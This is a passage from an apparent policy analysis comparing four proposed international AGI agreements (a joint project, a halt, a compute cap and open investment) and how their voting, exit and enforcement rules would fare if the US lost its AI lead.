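The possibility of a permanent advantage therefore weakens sunset clauses, scheduled reviews and gradual transfers of votes, because they all require members to wait. The founder becomes reluctant to share control just before a breakthrough, and the follower has a reason to act before one. Zhang describes a milder version in which each side invests more and moves faster because it fears the other will gain a decisive advantage.

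The danger of lasting dominance depends on whether AI research can keep accelerating without running short of chips, energy or experiments, and on whether a follower could copy the breakthrough quickly. If models leak within months, an advantage is less likely to become permanent. Theft therefore partly offsets the danger of dominance, but a founder that secured its models would bring that danger back.

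### Would slow-moving chip supply leave time to adjust?

The best argument for optimism is that advanced AI depends on hardware that few states can make. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the most advanced chips. Building a rival industry takes years, and large factories and data centres are much easier to observe than models.

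The United States also has a much larger lead in computing power than in models. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the large AI clusters it could track, while China had about 15 percent. To close that fivefold gap in four years, China would have to increase its computing power relative to America's by half every year. An annual formula like Intelsat's could shift votes in several steps over that period, but a five-year review could still come too late.

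AsiaOne reports that Bessent thinks China's own chips are "probably many years behind". His position gives him an interest in saying so, but he also said that Chinese companies were ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best they can buy under licence, because China was trying to build its own. Restrictions may therefore preserve the US lead for now while encouraging China to develop chips that would end it.

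The United States, which founded Pax Silica, also does not control the whole supply. Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that some observers see Pax Silica as a "club" whose insiders could enforce chokepoints in the semiconductor supply chain. Yet neither the Netherlands nor Taiwan is among the ten signatories of the San Francisco Declaration. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* lists Taiwan only as a guest, and names China among the places where raw material extraction and refining are concentrated. To use chips as leverage, the United States would need its partners' continued consent, and China could respond with leverage of its own.

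Access to computing power can also change faster than chip production. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened the rules on chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. A later administration could loosen them just as quickly, which would improve China's position without any new factories.

The larger difficulty is that a fivefold lead in computing power has come with a lead of only about seven months in models. Better methods and copying evidently make up for much of the shortage of chips. Chip supply could therefore give members a few years to renegotiate votes based on computing power, but they would have less time to agree on limits for what models can do.

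## How would proposed AI agreements fare if the founder lost its lead?

Pax Silica and the US–China dialogue do not limit AI development, but researchers have proposed arrangements that would limit it or share control of it. Four of the proposals are detailed enough to show how they might fare if the United States lost its lead.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes a joint project, modelled on Intelsat, to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which Forethought means AI that can do essentially every economically useful task people can, and more cheaply. The United States and eight allies would found the project, and members would stop training the most powerful models outside it.

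In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) instead propose that a coalition led by the United States and China stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans until it can be done safely, which might take decades.

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers a temporary cap on the computing power anyone may use to train a model. Finke's main concern is how such a cap should end.

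*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes leaving AGI development to companies but encouraging investors and governments around the world to buy shares in them. Bostrom describes this as close to the status quo.

| | Joint project | Halt | Temporary cap | Open investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | In proportion to equity, with 52 percent for the United States | The United States and China, each with a veto | The parties must agree; no weights proposed | By share, with more votes for some classes |
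| Duration | Interim, until five years after AGI or 2045, whichever is sooner | Unlimited, with a review every three years | Five years, plus two if the parties agree | No end date |
| Amendment | Two-thirds of votes | The United States and China together | No rule proposed | Company charters and national laws |
| Entry | Buy equity and accept the rules | Open to other states, but without a vote | No rule proposed | Buy shares |
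| Exit | No clause | 12 months' notice, and the leaver gives up its AI chips | Four months' notice | Sell shares |

### Can the founder's share of control change?

In Forethought's joint project, the other eight founders (Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) share 15 percent of the equity. Another 10 percent is for all countries "in good standing", meaning those that have neither trained very large models without permission nor attacked members. Other countries and companies can buy the remaining 23 percent in stages.

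Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States can make them alone. Major decisions, which need two-thirds of the votes, include which company builds the AGI, when to deploy a model and whether to amend the treaty.

The American 52 percent cannot fall without American consent, because the treaty fixes it and the other holders have at most 48 percent of the votes, short of the two-thirds needed to amend the treaty. Selling the 23 percent does not dilute the American share either. Unlike the original Intelsat, Forethought's version has no rule for updating shares.

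The American share of the votes could even rise, because equity owned by companies carries no votes. If companies bought the whole 23 percent, countries would own the other 77 percent. The United States, with 52 percent of the equity, would then have 67.5 percent of the votes (52/77), just enough to make major decisions alone. The same would be true at the start, before anyone had bought any of the 23 percent.

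Forethought's main proposal also requires two-thirds of the founders (six of nine) to agree to any major decision, but its draft treaty omits this condition. Restoring it would stop the United States from making major decisions alone, though the other members still could not reduce the US share.

The best chance of a change comes when members replace the interim treaty with "definitive arrangements". The draft sets a deadline for this but no terms that would apply if members failed to agree. If the interim terms then continued, as Intelsat's did, the United States could keep its majority by refusing every alternative.

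**The proposed halt would start with the United States and China in equal control.** The draft by Scher and colleagues makes them the first members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus. They can admit other members, and an amendment takes effect for every party as soon as the council agrees to it. States outside the council can recommend amendments but can't vote on them.

The draft bans any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and requires inspection of runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model when the draft appeared, had taken about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. A technical body proposes changes to these limits, and either council member can veto them. In an emergency, the body's director-general can change a limit immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both council members approve it.

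**Open investment moves profits more easily than control.** Bostrom suggests three classes of shares, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. Suppose a company has 9,000 class A shares, 900 class B and 100 class C. The class C shares would earn 1 percent of the profits but carry about 85 percent of the votes. A country that bought 2,000 class A shares would receive 20 percent of the profits and 1.7 percent of the votes, while one that bought 20 class C shares would receive 0.2 percent of the profits and 17 percent of the votes.

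Influence would therefore go to whoever could buy the high-vote shares, which Bostrom does not expect to trade freely. Sales of class B and C shares might be limited to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, with class C going to key parties as founder shares. The United States could offer the right to buy class C shares in return for help with chip export restrictions.

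Ordinary trading would mainly benefit rich investors and the managers of large funds. Bostrom cites an estimate that three American fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, control about a quarter of the votes in the large American companies in the S&P 500. He suggests that no country should hold more than perhaps 20 percent of an AI company. But the company's home government could block its products or exports no matter who owned the shares.

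### What if a member catches up over three years?

Finke discusses how a member might respond to an advancing outsider, but the proposals otherwise contain little about a lost lead. Most results in the three cases below are therefore inferences from the proposed rules. Where an agreement restricts training, a member "catches up" when it could match the United States if the restrictions ended, perhaps because it has acquired chips, engineers or better methods.

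If China joined the joint project, bought the whole 23 percent and caught up with the United States after three years, it would still have less than half as many votes and no way to gain more. A rising founder such as Japan would be worse off, because the eight smaller founders share a fixed 15 percent and only non-founders may buy the 23 percent. If AGI arrived in the second year, members could wait until the seventh year to agree on definitive arrangements.

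The rising member would be the one that wanted to break the agreement. The draft agreement has no withdrawal clause, so that member might have no right to leave under the Vienna Convention's default rule. If it left anyway and trained its own models, it would lose access to advanced chips and AI-related trade.

Some members would have more leverage than their votes suggest. Forethought proposes that countries essential to chip production could bring the United States into the project by threatening to withhold their equipment or supply China instead. They could repeat those threats later to get more votes.

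The halt handles China's rise much better, because China has an equal veto from the first day. As China caught up, its power would grow to match the control it already had, and no rule would need to change. The risk of a break comes earlier, from the United States. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement "cedes" the American technological lead, so a US government confident of keeping that lead has good reason not to sign.

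A third country would fare worse under the halt. If India caught up in three years, the first review conference would take place at about that time, and India would be invited. But India could join the council only if the United States and China both agreed, and China has already kept it out of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. India would then have a strong motive to leave a regime whose terms two other states could rewrite without it.

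Under Finke's cap, a member could catch up without breaking any rule, since the cap limits computing power but not improvements in data or methods. The agreement would respond in its fifth year, two years after the member caught up. By then a new organization would have proposed conditions for relaxing the cap, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and damage to society. If the parties rejected these conditions and could not agree on an extension, the cap would end.

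That reversion point favours whichever state expects to do best in an unrestricted race. A founder that saw its lead shrinking might give four months' notice in the first year, while it was still ahead, rather than wait for the fifth. The cap also keeps the founder from using its larger stock of chips to stay ahead, which gives it another reason to leave.

With open investment, a rising state could buy shares on any trading day, but it would probably put more effort into its own companies. Bostrom expects rivals such as China to pursue separate projects even if they have invested heavily in American ones. A stake might make them somewhat less eager to race. Neither side would have to break an agreement to race, because share ownership alone does not restrain any state. Bostrom leaves restraints to national regulation and any international agreements that governments add.

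### What if a member overtakes within months?

Leads can change quickly when someone finds a better way to train models. Scher and colleagues cite estimates that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds every year. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut it by a factor of 7.2.

Suppose a Chinese laboratory makes another discovery of that size during the halt. A training run at the legal limit of 10²⁴ operations could then produce a model that used to take 7.2 × 10²⁴. The director-general would have to lower the limit to about 1.4 × 10²³ to make it as strict as before.

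The director-general could lower the limit the same day, but the lower limit would lapse after thirty days if China withheld its approval. A surprise inspection also needs the consent of the whole council, so either China or the United States could veto one on its own territory.

The halt is better protected at sites that members have declared, where American and Chinese inspectors must both approve every training run above 10²². The United States could therefore refuse any run that used the new method. The draft also bans research into such methods. China could exploit its discovery only by breaking the agreement, probably in secret, and it would gain more from doing so than any other member.

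A smaller state that made the same discovery would face a much tougher regime, because it would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours if the United States and China agreed to inspect a suspected site. The halt is thus strongest against states that could not challenge the leaders anyway.

The joint project would respond fastest, but its response would probably anger the new leader. Its members may not train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations without permission, and the project can change this limit. The draft does not list such a change among the major decisions, so the United States could apparently lower the limit alone. It could do so to stop a rival's new method even if the method was safe, which would give the rival good reason to leave.

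The United States might also be tempted to take over the project before losing its lead, and half of the data centres would be on American soil. To prevent a takeover, Forethought's proposal would give leaders of every founding country access to switches that can shut the data centres down. If technically feasible, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted models, and nobody could decrypt them without the consent of two-thirds of the founders. These safeguards would protect the other members against a declining founder better than their votes would.

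Finke's cap would reverse the usual incentives. A member with a better method would be ahead and might happily stay, because the cap would prevent the United States from using its extra chips to catch up. The United States would want to leave, and it could be free of the cap in four months. China would be free at the same time if it gave notice on the same day, but waiting two months would keep it bound for two months longer.

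Under open investment, share prices would react within minutes, but control of the leading company would not have to change. The company's home government would be the most tempted to interfere. It might nationalize the company, ban foreign owners or stop exports, whether it had just gained the lead or feared losing it.

Bostrom cites the Manhattan Project as a warning. In 1943 and 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in writing to cooperate on atomic energy and to continue full cooperation after the war. In 1946, after the project had succeeded, the US Congress passed a law that cut Britain off from the technology the two countries had developed together.

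He argues that shareholders would have better protection than treaty partners. Congress can override a treaty within American law by passing a later act, while the Constitution requires the government to compensate owners, including foreigners, when it takes their property. But compensation would not restore the say over AGI that a state had bought shares to gain. The United States has also frozen foreign assets during security crises, which is when investors would most need protection.

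Physical control might work better. Bostrom suggests giving several countries digital keys and requiring data centres to receive regular signals from a minimum number of those countries to keep running. With nine countries and a minimum of four signals, at least six countries would have to withhold their signals to shut the data centres down.

### What if an outsider overtakes?

Finke's four-month notice period is based on a case in which a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, gets enough chips for a training run as large as the cap allows and starts to build a data centre for them. The members should be able to leave in time to stay ahead.

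Finke assumes that a training run at the cap would need roughly one American data centre of the kind used for leading models. The fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale centre takes 12 months, but one company completed a leading facility in about four. Finke uses the shorter time. As a treaty notice period, four months is also fairly short, at the 28th percentile of the notice periods in 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau studied.

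If a member gives notice on the day construction begins, its position depends on how fast the outsider builds:

| Outsider's construction time | With four months' notice | With 12 months' notice |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | Outsider is ready 2 months before the member is free | Outsider is ready 10 months before |
| 4 months | Both at the same time | Outsider is ready 8 months before |
| 12 months | Member is free 8 months before the outsider is ready | Both at the same time |

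Every month the member takes to notice the construction or decide what to do puts it another month behind. Finke's calculation assumes that construction does not speed up and that members cannot predict or prevent the outsider's build-up. If they could see chips moving months ahead, they could give notice earlier, and a longer notice period would be safe.

Under the proposed halt, parties would respond with force if necessary, instead of letting members leave. Only parties may own or operate large numbers of AI chips, and the coalition tries to deny them to everybody else. If there is credible evidence that a state is trying to build superintelligence, any party may take "Protective Actions" such as cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes, normally after sanctions and other measures have failed. One state can act immediately because the council reviews these actions afterwards.

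This response is fast, but whether it works depends on the outsider. Sabotage might delay a small country with one large data centre. An outsider with nuclear weapons could retaliate, so members might decide that a strike would be more dangerous than the AI. Scher and colleagues accept that leaders may have to weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

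The joint project could try to outspend the outsider. Forethought wants it to fund training runs three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, and the United States could approve more spending with its simple majority. But the lead is partly meant to let the project slow down at dangerous moments. If an outsider were ahead, the project would lose that option, and its members might want to cut back on testing.

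Bringing the outsider in would be difficult. It could buy at most 23 percent of the equity, plus a small part of the 10 percent for countries in good standing, and it would have to stop training large models of its own. A country that had just taken the lead would have little reason to accept those terms. Members could offer better terms only by amending the treaty, and any amendment would need American consent.

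Members that wanted to leave the joint project would have to rely on general treaty law. Finke thinks a realistic chance of an outsider overtaking the members could count as a fundamental change of circumstances under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention. That argument would be hard to win, because anybody negotiating an AI treaty would have foreseen the danger from outsiders.

Open investment does not separate members from outsiders in the same way. If the new leader's companies sold shares abroad, Americans could buy them, and Bostrom notes that investors could spread their money across all the likely winners. But a government that thought its companies were about to win might not let foreigners buy in. American investors would then have no say over the winners, because they would only hold shares in the companies that lost.

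### Should members be able to leave?

The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would be very hard to leave. A withdrawing state must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, help the others certify that it will be unable to build dangerous AI. It must hand over its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment, or make them permanently unusable. A cluster counts as large if it is more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. After the state leaves, the other parties can still act against it if it tries to build superintelligence.

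Their best argument is that a single departure could defeat the purpose of the agreement. If one country left and raced to build superintelligence, others might follow, and whoever built it first could endanger everybody. A trade regime can recover from a broken promise, but they think there would be no second chance here. They also point to North Korea, which left the NPT, accepted sanctions and kept its nuclear programme.

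A large loss from leaving can also make the members' promises more believable, as in the earlier worked example. If leaving meant giving up its chips, a member would have a very poor outside option, as would the founder. Neither could use its years in the agreement to prepare for a race and then leave with everything it had built.

Finke's best argument for allowing exit is that a member might otherwise have to obey the cap while an outsider overtook it. Governments may also change their minds about AI's dangers and benefits faster than they do on other subjects, and they are more likely to cheat if they have no legal way out. Finke assumes members cannot switch off each other's chips, so the main penalty for cheating is a damaged reputation. A treaty that banned withdrawal could not stop a great power from leaving.

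Finke disagrees with Scher and colleagues less than their rules suggest. They differ largely on whether a coalition led by the United States and China could bring in or suppress every outsider with a realistic chance of building leading AI. Scher and colleagues think it could. Finke would not recommend a withdrawal clause if there were no such outsiders.

Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China stopped advancing AI, the next closest country would catch up in a couple of years. That gives the coalition some time to act, and the coalition controls most of the equipment an outsider would need. The precedents they cite are less reassuring. For example, the cyberweapon Stuxnet destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges, but Israel and the United States were still bombing Iranian nuclear sites 15 years later.

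The answer also depends on whether the agreement restricts research. If the number of operations needed for a given ability continued to fall to a third every year, it would drop by a factor of 243 over the five years of Finke's cap. Many more countries could then build models that only the leaders can build today. The halt is meant to prevent this by banning the research that reduces the number of operations, so an exit clause is less necessary there. Finke's exit clause is more valuable under a cap on computing power alone, because outsiders could build more capable models every year.

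Finke also cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty to argue against exit clauses. The precedent is weak because the treaty only delayed exit, and Japan ended it at the first opportunity.

The halt's barriers to leaving are weak in practice because a state has to surrender its chips after it has decided to leave, when it has the least reason to cooperate. If the United States or China refused, the other would have to accept this or threaten a nuclear power. Scher and colleagues mention ways to secure the penalty in advance, such as shared switches that could permanently disable chips, licences that several countries must renew, or data centres in third countries. Their draft includes none of these, and without a measure like them the barrier would probably stop only weaker states from leaving.

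Finke's clause has the opposite problem, because it could help a declining founder as much as one threatened by an outsider. Members generally judge for themselves what counts as an extraordinary event, so the United States could leave because China was catching up, and after four months it would be free to use its larger stock of chips. China would know this from the start and might be reluctant to rely on the cap.

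An outsider's progress does not have to free a member from every obligation. Finke's cap could work like the escalator clause in the 1930 London Naval Treaty and rise for all members when they had evidence that an outsider was about to reach it.
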